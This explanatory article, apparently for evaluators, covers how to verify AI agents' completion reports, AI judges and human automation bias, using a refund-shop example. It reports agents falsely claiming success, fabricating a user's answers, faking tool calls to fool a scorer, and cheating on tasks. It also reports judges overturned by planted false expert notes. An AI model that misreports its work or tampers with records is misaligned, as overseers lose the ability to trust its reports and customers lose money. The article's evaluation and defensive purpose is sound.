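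Of eleven models tested on the full set of tasks, four usually left the tag out. Among those that supplied it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before acting and about 88% after finishing, but only 6% to 12% in between. In the models that did worst mid-task, most wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed. A manager watching those tags would have thought nothing had happened yet, after the agent had already changed the customer's account.

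GPT-6 Astra had the opposite pattern. Once the researchers removed formatting that their scoring program couldn't read, its tags were right every time mid-task but only 48% of the time after the work was complete. All its errors at that point understated its progress. Some may reflect a different reading of the tag, since an agent that correctly hands a customer to a human may have finished its work without solving the problem. Either way, self-reports don't always overstate success, and marking every report down would be wrong for this model.

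Wang and colleagues also wrote scripted tasks in which they could change one part of the situation. When they removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although the task was just as unfinished as before. The refund agent will face the same situation whenever a claim above £200 goes to staff for approval, so the shop should check that the agent doesn't mark the claim complete before anyone has paid it.

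The study doesn't explain why the errors occur, and its results come from particular models in particular software. Adding a reminder or telling the model the true stage did not generally close the gap. A ticketing system that can read the ledger should use it to decide when a refund case is over.

### Scoring the work and the report separately

Evaluators can learn more by scoring the work and the report separately. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, did this with 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as finding a lamp and switching it on. Two of the models they tested, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, achieved the right result in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. When success also required a correct final report, their scores fell to 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B often reached the goal but carried on until it ran out of steps. With only one of these scores, an evaluator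 would not see that the models did the tasks about equally well but differed in how often they reported success correctly.

The verdict on a system can depend heavily on how an evaluator treats apparent success. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

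METR says neither figure is robust, and both come from a test before the model was in wide use, so they don't show how often it cheats when working for real customers. But one scoring decision changed the result more than twentyfold for the same runs of the same model.

### Mistake or deception

An agent that gives a false report may have misread the evidence, though people who catch it often say that it lied. A report is deceptive only if the system had in some sense registered the truth and made the false statement in order to mislead. A trace can prove that a report is false, but it can seldom prove that intention.

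In what looks like a mistake, an agent ran a code checker and read too much into its output. It kept only the line showing how many files had been checked and that no fixes had been applied, then reported "All clean". Yang and colleagues point out that the checker prints this line even when it has found errors.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that was supposed to interview a user about design decisions and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. Each time, the agent wrote down a specific choice, and it saved the list as the user's decisions. This counts as fabrication under the study's scoring rules, because an empty reply contains nothing the agent could have misread.

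When the user asked where the answers had come from, the agent replied that it had effectively made them all up. The trace confirms that it did, but the admission doesn't establish why. It is another self-report, and an agent facing an angry user may confess as readily as it earlier claimed success. Better evidence of intent would be reasoning, written before the report, in which the agent notes that a test failed and then decides to report a pass. The scoring rules also treat that case as flagrant.

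*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as a mismatch between the final report and the trace, which avoids the question of intent. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three small open models to predict when a mismatch was likely, and prompted the model to review its work whenever the risk was high. This reduced false completion reports by 40.6% on average. The result shows that a model's internal activity carries information about the mismatch, but it doesn't show that the model means to deceive. The researchers deliberately obstructed the tasks with missing files and broken tools, and they balanced their sample, so their data don't show how often false reports occur naturally.

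Training could explain false reports of success whether or not the model intends to deceive. If the people or programs that grade a model during training can't tell finished work from a convincing claim of it, they will reward both. OpenAI gave this explanation for false claims by its model o3, and tried to fix the problem by rewarding admissions of failure on impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, but did not test whether training was the cause.

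The cause of a false report doesn't change the success rate, because the customer with the cracked kettle has lost money either way, but it does affect how far the evaluator can trust the rest of the evidence. An agent that only misreads its results will leave an accurate trace, but some agents have tampered with the trace too. When OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, they expected the scorer to inspect their records. According to METR's investigation, which Smyth and colleagues cite, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. That case was extreme, and a refund agent has less opportunity to tamper, but it is a good reason to store logs where the agent can't edit them.

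### What the reports are good for

Self-reports are still useful. Yang and colleagues found no false or unsupported claim in 273 (63%) of the 435 reports they studied. Even the wrong reports were mostly based on real work. In the pull-request case, the merged code and passing tests both existed, and once the agent found out where it had pushed them, it only had to deliver them to the right place.

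A good report also helps a reviewer decide where to look. In one of the proof-reviewing runs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, named the groups they came from, and called 113 unread proofs "the main gap". A reviewer could immediately assign those 113 proofs to a colleague. Similarly, if an agent reports the error code when a payment fails, the shop doesn't have to search the trace for it.

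Admissions of failure usually deserve more belief than claims of success, because most errors in final reports are false claims of success. The shop should therefore avoid punishing these admissions. If managers treat every "I could not complete this" as a fault in the agent and every "refund processed" as a success, they will favour whichever version of the agent admits the fewest failures. The opposite policy also causes problems, because it can favour an agent that hedges every statement and gives the reviewer nothing to act on.

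### Checking a report claim by claim

It is better for a reviewer to break a report into claims and check each against a record that the agent did not write than to ask whether the report seems right, which is a judgment of the writing.

1. **Split the report.** Save it exactly as the agent delivered it and list every statement that could be true or false on its own. "I verified your order and issued the refund" contains two claims.
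2. **Add what is missing.** Compare the list with the definition of success and add any requirement that the agent didn't mention. This catches the silent gaps.
3. **Name the record in advance.** For each claim, write down what would settle it before looking. Otherwise, it is tempting to accept whatever turns up first.
4. **Use a record from outside the agent.** For the payment, that is the ledger. In the trace, the agent writes its own reasoning, while tool responses come from elsewhere and are usable if the agent can't alter the log.
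5. **Match the details.** Check that the record concerns the same customer, order, amount and date. A payment to the right person for last month's toaster proves nothing about the kettle.
6. **Mark each claim supported, contradicted or unknown.** An unknown claim stays unknown, even if everything around it is true.

Suppose the agent closed the kettle case with a note that it had confirmed the customer's identity, found the claim valid, processed the refund and told the customer. The check might produce the following results (the note and the results are invented).

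| Claim | Record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Identity confirmed | Log kept by the identity service | Supported |
| Claim valid | Order, photos and policy, judged by staff who haven't seen the agent's decision | Supported |
| Refund processed | Payment provider's ledger | Contradicted, because there is no payment |
| Customer informed | Mail server's log | Supported, although the message was false |

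Three of the four claims are true, and a reviewer who checked only the first two would have approved the case. Scoring the report as 75% accurate would be just as misleading. The shop should check the payment claim first, because it decides the outcome, and spend less time on claims that would change nothing if they were wrong.

Even a complete record can't show that the agent did the thinking it claims. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that it had checked the proof line by line. A log would still have shown that the model opened the file. Similarly, if an agent reports "I reviewed the photos", the record can establish that it had access to them, but someone still has to judge whether its conclusion was right.

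Software can do part of the splitting and matching. Yang and colleagues built a detector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that lists the claims in a report and compares each with the earlier trace. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the false or unsupported ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same model caught 60% when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims. They recommend using the detector to assist human review, not replace it.

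## Using another AI model as the judge

The refund shop could pay people to check every report claim by claim. If each report took five minutes (an invented figure), checking 10,000 a month would take more than 830 hours, or about five full-time staff. An AI judge, a model that decides whether another system's work succeeded, takes only seconds per case. The saving is greater for long jobs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, cites the high cost of human evaluation as the reason many researchers have turned to AI judges, since a single run can involve hundreds of steps.

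### How a judge reaches a verdict

Whoever sets up the judge must choose whether it sees only the customer's request and the agent's reply or the whole trace. An agentic judge also has tools, so it can open files or query a database itself.

Somebody also has to write the question the judge answers, which can be as broad as "did the agent complete the task?" or can list criteria. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) had a judge check whether a marketing assistant's answers addressed the request, avoided made-up facts and stayed within safe limits. An answer had to pass all three to be acceptable.

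Many judges also output a confidence level, which the evaluator can convert into a suspicion score. For example, 90% confidence that a refund succeeded gives a score of 0.1, and 90% confidence that it failed gives 0.9. The evaluator then picks a cutoff and treats every case above it as a suspected failure. A lower cutoff catches more failures but also flags more successful cases.

Because results depend on the cutoff, researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on it. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen failed case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. The share of failures in the data doesn't affect AUROC, because each comparison uses one case of each kind. For the same reason,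 the shop can't work out from AUROC how many of its flags will be false alarms.

### How well judges detect false success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani tested judges on the kind of failure in the kettle case. He used 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models on τ²-bench. This benchmark checks the final state of the database, so he knew which runs had failed regardless of what the agent said.

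| Tasks | Runs | Failures | Share of failures that were false successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this independent check may discourage false claims, but he treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only domain where the customer could check, and it may differ from the others in other ways. The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

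Advani asked five models to judge a sample of about 300 of these runs, split roughly equally between false successes, real successes and honest failures, in which the agent admitted it hadn't done the task. He calculated AUROC using only the false and real successes. He tried five prompts, including one that had the judge go through the conversation turn by turn, one that gave it a checklist and one that left out the agent's closing message. In a further test, he gave three of the judges the benchmark's specification of the task, including the actions a correct run should contain.

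Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge, with an AUROC of 0.64 when it didn't see the closing message. Several combinations of judge and prompt did no better than guessing. Giving judges the specification didn't help much, which suggests that lack of information wasn't the main problem.

A simple text classifier scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It counts words and pairs of words in a conversation and learns from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

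The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which newer models have since replaced. The result is good evidence that asking a model whether the agent succeeded can fail badly, but weak evidence about what the best current models can do. Accuracy also depends on the judging method, as Yang and colleagues showed with their claim-by-claim detector.

### Confident wording

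Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three of the judges gave runs that ended with phrases such as "has been processed" failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that ended with an admission of failure. Some of that gap is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure usually has failed.

A small experiment gives more direct evidence. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest admissions of failure as confident reports of success, without changing the agent's actions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases, which would be a commission error in a human reviewer.

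Advani also studied 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated apps for tasks such as payments and email. The agents had claimed success in 75.8% of them. Those agents ran on older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, so the percentage is weak evidence about current agents.

Judges reached an AUROC of at most 0.54 on the app runs, but this doesn't show that they missed failures, because the sample had no successful runs, only 100 false successes and 100 honest failures. The judges had to rate whether the agent completed its task, and the right answer was "no" every time. A perfect judge would have given every run the same score, which produces an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier scored 0.95 on similar data, but Advani had trained it for a different task, telling the two kinds of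 failure apart.

The customer-service labels have their own weakness because they came partly from wording. A failed run counted as a false success if its closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" and no phrase such as "I cannot". Human labels matched these labels in 91.5% of 200 cases. But Advani didn't select the successful runs by their wording, so the classifier could gain some of its score by learning the labelling rule. To test for this, he removed the 30 most useful features, which barely changed the result. He also hid the closing message, which lowered AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.924 in an easier version of the test. These checks make it unlikely that the rule explains most of the score.

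A classifier also has to learn the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.69 or below. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind of failure from the new domain raised the best version's AUROC back to 0.83. The shop would therefore need to find about 100 of its own false successes in the ledger before it could expect a classifier to work.

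### Checking the triage figures

Triage means using the scores to decide which cases people should look at first. Advani reports that if people review the most suspicious tenth of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These percentages aren't comparable, because he measured them on sets with very different shares of false successes.

The published figures reveal those shares. The flagged runs that really are false successes can be counted in two ways, which must give the same number:

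share flagged × share of flags that are correct = share of false successes in the set × share of them found

The classifier's flags were correct 50% of the time, so false successes made up 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, of its test set. The judge's flags were correct 58% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 45%. Advani's sample sizes confirm both results.

| When a tenth of runs is flagged | Classifier | Best judge |
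|---|---|---|
| False successes found | 72% | 13% |
| Flags that were correct | 50% | 58% |
| Implied share of false successes in the set | 7% | 45% |
| Most that a perfect tool could find | 100% | 22% |

In a set of 100 runs with 45 false successes, even a perfect judge that flags ten runs can find only ten of the 45, or 22%. Flagging ten runs at random would find 10% of the false successes on average. The judge's 13% is therefore poor, but comparing it with 72% makes it look much worse than it is.

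A fairer comparison would test the judge and the classifier on a set in which 7% of runs are false successes. If the judge were still as likely to flag each kind of run, it would find roughly 16% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of all runs, and only about 11% of its flags would be correct. The classifier would still find several times as many false successes, and the judge's apparent advantage in the accuracy of its flags, 58% against 50%, would disappear. These estimates are rough because the judge's figures come from only about 200 runs.

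The classifier's 72% may also be too high for new tasks. Its published triage results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.9. That is closer to its score when the same tasks could appear in both training and testing than to its 0.83 on unseen tasks. Comparing the AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.64 is safer, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes were in either set.

### Showing the judge more of the work

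Judges can do better when they see the agent's steps and have a written procedure to compare them with. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this on a simulated support desk that handles refunds. The procedure required the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before paying. Mohammadi copied correct scripted runs and inserted one fault into each copy, which gave 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones.

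In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent made an error such as skipping the eligibility check or paying the wrong amount, but its reply was identical to the one in the correct version. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the correct versions just as often, because the requests and replies were the same, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

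An evaluator who tests a judge only on known failures would miss this, so the test should include matching examples of correct work. False alarms matter even more in live use, where most work is correct. Across all the faults, this judge flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of correct ones. If 500 of the shop's 10,000 cases were faulty (an invented figure), the judge would flag about 3,400 cases, of which about 3,100 would be correct.

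When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. But it rarely flagged invented promises in the agent's reply. Of the four such promises, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. The shop should therefore have one check for the agent's actions and another that compares each statement in the reply with the records.

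Advani's judges also saw the whole conversation, and telling them to go through it turn by turn didn't help much. Several differences between the two tests could explain this. Mohammadi's runs were short and scripted, with one fault in each, while Advani's were longer conversations containing the agents' own mistakes. Mohammadi's judge was also given the rules. However, a smaller model with the same rules flagged every correct run, so a written procedure isn't enough.

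Agentic judges can use tools to check evidence outside the trace. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with judges that only read, using 516 runs of web search, database and file work, and office software. It measured F1, which combines the share of positive cases a judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and reaches 1 when both are perfect. Tools raised F1 by 0.13 on average, but only to 0.72. Shi and colleagues gave tools to just two models because of cost, a small version of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so a stronger model might score higher.

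Ordinary code does better than an AI judge when it can read the answer directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares an AI judge that looks at screenshots with a coded check that reads the exact state of the application. On 120 tasks, the code agreed with people's verdicts 113 times and the judge 95 times. The judge agreed with people on 92.2% of individual requirements, but each task had several requirements, and one mistake could change the verdict. The shop should use code to look up each payment in the ledger, and an AI judge for anything the ledger doesn't record, such as whether the agent described the refund policy accurately.

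### When someone has already told the judge the answer

A judge with access to the evidence may still not follow it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four agentic judges on about 980 runs, including database work, file management and software repairs. The judges were right 70.5% to 76.3% of the time without any outside hint. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

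In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that it held all 200, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then marked the run as a failure, explaining that it would "defer to the expert's judgment".

On average across the judges and datasets, the note overturned 31% of correct verdicts. The rate ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3-235B on database tasks (36 of 47 verdicts). Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note, but its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 47.0% when false notes contradicted its correct verdicts. In most of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before abandoning it. AI models also classified these reversals, so the exact shares are uncertain.

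A note that asserted a fault moved the judge roughly two to three times as far as one that asked it to check for the fault. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run overturned about 11% of correct verdicts. A claim placed among the agent's own messages had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. The refund agent makes this kind of claim when it writes "I have verified your claim", which appears in every case the judge reads.

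Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This cut harmful reversals from 18% of correct verdicts to 5%, but it also cut helpful corrections, in which the note led the judge to fix a wrong verdict, from 30% of wrong verdicts to 12%. About a third of the helpful corrections across the four judges came from a check that the judge had skipped the first time, so some of the lost corrections were valuable.

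The instruction is probably still worth including. Suppose a judge would get 750 of 1,000 cases right without a note, and every case comes with a note that contradicts the judge's verdict. At the rates above, a judge without the instruction would change 135 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 75 wrong verdicts to correct ones, a net loss of 60. With the instruction, it would change about 38 correct verdicts and 30 wrong ones, a net loss of about eight. The result could differ if the notes were usually right.

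It would be better to keep earlier verdicts out of the judge's input. If a staff member at a shop suspects that a payment failed, the shop can ask the judge to look for the payment without mentioning the suspicion.

A small pilot on medical images found similar behaviour in a newer model. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, gave Claude Opus 5 false findings about images it had already read correctly. It dropped its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding was a statement attributed to a radiologist, and in 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The findings also differed in format, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the difference.

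The written explanations did not help reveal the change. In one case, the model first described a normal diaphragm, then accepted the false finding and described the same diaphragm as abnormal, as though this were visible in the image. A judge's detailed explanation is therefore weak evidence that it based its verdict on the evidence it was given.

### Measuring agreement with people

Evaluators often check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Maiorano did this with 60 answers from the marketing assistant. Two people and an AI judge assessed each answer without seeing the automated tests' verdict.

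The two people agreed on 83.3% of the answers, but people who accept most answers will often agree by chance. If two reviewers each accepted 85% of answers at random, they would agree about 75% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

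A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two people had a kappa of only 0.359. By back-calculation, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, and they exceeded that by about nine percentage points out of a possible 26.

| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 83.3% | 0.359 |
| AI judge and person 1 | 80.0% | 0.444 |
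| AI judge and person 2 | 73.3% | 0.149 |

The judge agreed with person 1 less often than person 2 did, but its kappa with person 1 was higher because the two people's verdicts were more likely to match by chance. An evaluator would have called the judge moderately good after calibrating it against person 1, but nearly useless after calibrating it against person 2. With 60 answers, these differences could partly be luck. Because agreement between the two people was low, nobody can tell from these figures how often the judge was right.

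The shop should have two staff members judge the same sample before comparing either with an AI judge. If the two disagree about what makes a claim valid, the shop needs to clarify the policy first. For payments, it can skip this step and compare the judge with the ledger.

Maiorano also compared the judge with the automated tests. The judge accepted 13 of the 20 answers that the tests had rejected. All 13 had been too slow or had gone through the wrong part of the system, and neither fault shows in the text. The judge also rejected nine answers that the tests had passed, for reasons such as made-up feature names and replies that broke off early. Agreement was low (a kappa of 0.13), largely because the judge and the tests checked for different faults, so a team could reasonably use both.

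### Judges from the same supplier

The marketing assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it. Maiorano acknowledges that a judge from the same family may share the system's biases. Brown and colleagues suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored its own work. It changed fewer verdicts than Opus 4.7 on the two datasets where Sonnet had produced the runs.

The simplest precaution for the refund shop is to use a judge from a different supplier. This guards against a model's bias toward its own output, but a confident message may still mislead the judge.

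### Which decisions a judge can support

A judge can help the shop choose which cases people should read first. A mistake in that choice wastes some reviewing time or leaves a failure undetected, as it would have been without the judge. People also need to read a random sample of the cases the judge didn't flag, because otherwise nobody will find the failures it missed. Reviewers should judge flagged cases before seeing the AI judge's verdict, which could bias them as the agent's message does.

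A judge can also give an early warning. Suppose it normally flags 4% of cases and one day flags 12%. Something has probably changed, and someone should check the ledger that day. The cause could be a fault in the agent, a new kind of request or an update to the judge. The shop should record which version of the judge it used so that it can check for an update.

Comparing two versions of the refund agent is riskier because the judge may prefer a new version that writes more confidently, even if it issues no more correct refunds. If both versions handle the same requests, some of the judge's errors will affect them equally and cancel out, but this preference won't. The shop should check the ledger to confirm any improvement before switching versions.

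An evaluator can't tell from a judge's verdicts alone whether the agent met its goal for the month. The shop allows failures in up to 3% of cases. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but with a sample that small, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, enough to make an agent that had made no mistakes appear to miss its goal. The evaluator would first have to measure the judge's errors against ground truth and correct the agent's success rate for them.

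## What to expect of human reviewers

The ledger shows whether the refund shop paid a customer, but the shop needs people to decide whether a claim was valid and to check how often an AI judge is wrong. The evaluator therefore needs a rough estimate of how many failures reviewers will approve. Psychologists have studied a similar question since the early 1990s by giving people an automated aid that is sometimes wrong and counting the errors they miss.

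### Early experiments with imperfect automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports what it describes as the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people worse at detecting automation failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions, tracking a target by hand and managing the fuel in several tanks while software monitored gauges for malfunctions.

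The paper covers two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described what appears to be the first, which tested 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The refund agent creates much the same situation when it closes a failed refund as resolved.

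One group had software with constant reliability. For half of this group, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, and for the other half it caught 9. A second group had software that alternated between these two levels. The experimenters told all participants that the software was not completely reliable, and instructed them to catch whatever it missed but to focus on the other two tasks.

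After the fourth block, people with the alternating software were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. People with the unchanging software caught far fewer, and the gap was statistically significant in every block after the first. The software then stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes. People used to the unchanging software improved but still didn't catch up with the others.

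In the other experiment in the 1993 paper, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the software's reliability varied. People could evidently do the monitoring, but failed at it when they also had two other jobs.

In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, some of the 80 students worked without an aid. These students noticed nearly all the events that the aid failed to announce to the others, so the aid clearly caused most of the other group's omissions.

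### Annotators checking an AI's answers

The experiment closest to the shop's review is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. (Scopes are categories of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from the electricity it buys.) The researchers had written the statements, basing the errors on those language models had made in earlier work.

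Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. How often people caught an error depended heavily on what kind it was:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Number that broke the reporting rules | 31% |

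More than two-thirds of people accepted a figure that broke the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Similarly, a reviewer in the refund shop may notice that the agent refunded £14 instead of £41, but accept a refund that the policy excludes.

We can't attribute all of those misses to the AI's suggestions, because nobody did the task without suggestions, as Beck and colleagues acknowledge. Some people may not have understood the rules. The AI's figure for one table was correct, but people could recognise this only if they knew two methods of accounting for electricity, and 79% rejected it. Deference to the AI can't explain those rejections, and the same lack of knowledge probably explains why some of the 69% who accepted the rule-breaking figure did so.

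### Pathologists with and without advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) has a better comparison because it includes each person's unaided answer. The researchers asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. One common method requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it correctly placed the sample above or below that threshold.

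The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with predictions from a real AI model, which made substantial errors on about half the images. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, in agreement with a wrong prediction. Experts moved from the wrong side to the right side when the prediction was correct in only 29. Advice can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still do slightly more harm than good to decisions that depend on a threshold.

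The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start, so it is not the chance that an expert will accept wrong advice. If only 200 of the 560 estimates had combined a correct first answer with wrong advice (an invented figure), experts would have changed to a wrong answer in 19% of them. However, nobody repeated the task without AI. Some experts whose first estimate was near 25% might have crossed that threshold anyway, so the AI may not have caused all 38 changes.

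Automation bias affects clinicians as well as students and online workers. Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with a 2012 review of clinical decision aids by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which found that clinicians abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. They also cite a 2017 analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice increased the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%.

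### Cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds to look. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022, and who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university.

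After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2% of the time. These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer. The paper's lower rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

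Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI training may explain the gap. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. The public responded about equally to well-tested and less-tested sources.

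The experiment can't show that training caused any of this, because the groups differed in several other ways. The cadets were at an American academy, took part three years later and had much higher practice scores. The stakes were also imaginary, and the experiment doesn't show how the cadets would behave in a real operation with a system they had used for months.

The experiments measured different things, as the comparison below shows:

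| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors accepted or missed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's flight simulation | 80 students | About 65% of wrong directives and 41% of unannounced events | Students without an aid, who missed 3% of those events |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 18% to 69% of wrong figures, depending on the error | None without suggestions |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | 7% of all aided estimates went from right to wrong | The same experts' earlier answers |
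| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | An estimated 8% of wrong AI recommendations for cadets and 18% for the public | Each person's first answer |

The table shows that a catch rate of 100% would be very unusual, so any evaluator who assumes one needs evidence for it. The refund shop can't use a number from the table as its own reviewers' catch rate.

### Why reviewers miss errors

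One reason is that rejecting an answer often takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring a random half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%).

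That is a small effect from a task with only ten tables, but it matters for an evaluator who relies on approval rates. Suppose the shop lets reviewers approve a refund with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it. If the shop makes the form longer, approvals may rise even though the agent's work hasn't changed. The researchers suspected that the burden would affect people more during a longer task, but they didn't test this.

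Other work also takes up the reviewer's attention. This best explains why the two experiments in the 1993 paper had different results, since people monitored well when they had nothing else to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* also gives attention a central role in both complacency and automation bias. A refund reviewer who handles approvals between phone calls is in a similar position to someone watching gauges while steering.

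Time pressure has a less certain effect. In the pathology experiment, experts crossed to the wrong side of the threshold 19 times with the ten-second limit and 19 times without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but the cases were so few and the errors so widely scattered that this difference could be due to chance. The experiment gave firmer evidence that experts moved closer to the AI's predictions when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely, their average rose from 0.48 without the limit to 0.54 with it.

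People also stop checking when a system's behaviour never gives them a reason to reconsider it. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference between unchanging and alternating software from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that people form when they first meet something and reinforce whenever they meet it again in the same form. Software whose performance varies keeps them from forming such a view. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, also found more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

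Early impressions had no such effect on the annotators. Beck and colleagues showed some participants three correct AI figures first and others three wrong ones, and both groups handled the next seven in much the same way. But participants spent less than four minutes on those first three tables, whereas the flight simulation took about 20 minutes to produce a substantial gap. A few good or bad cases early on may be too little to create or destroy trust. Refund reviewers work with the same agent for months, so the simulation is probably a better guide to their behavior.

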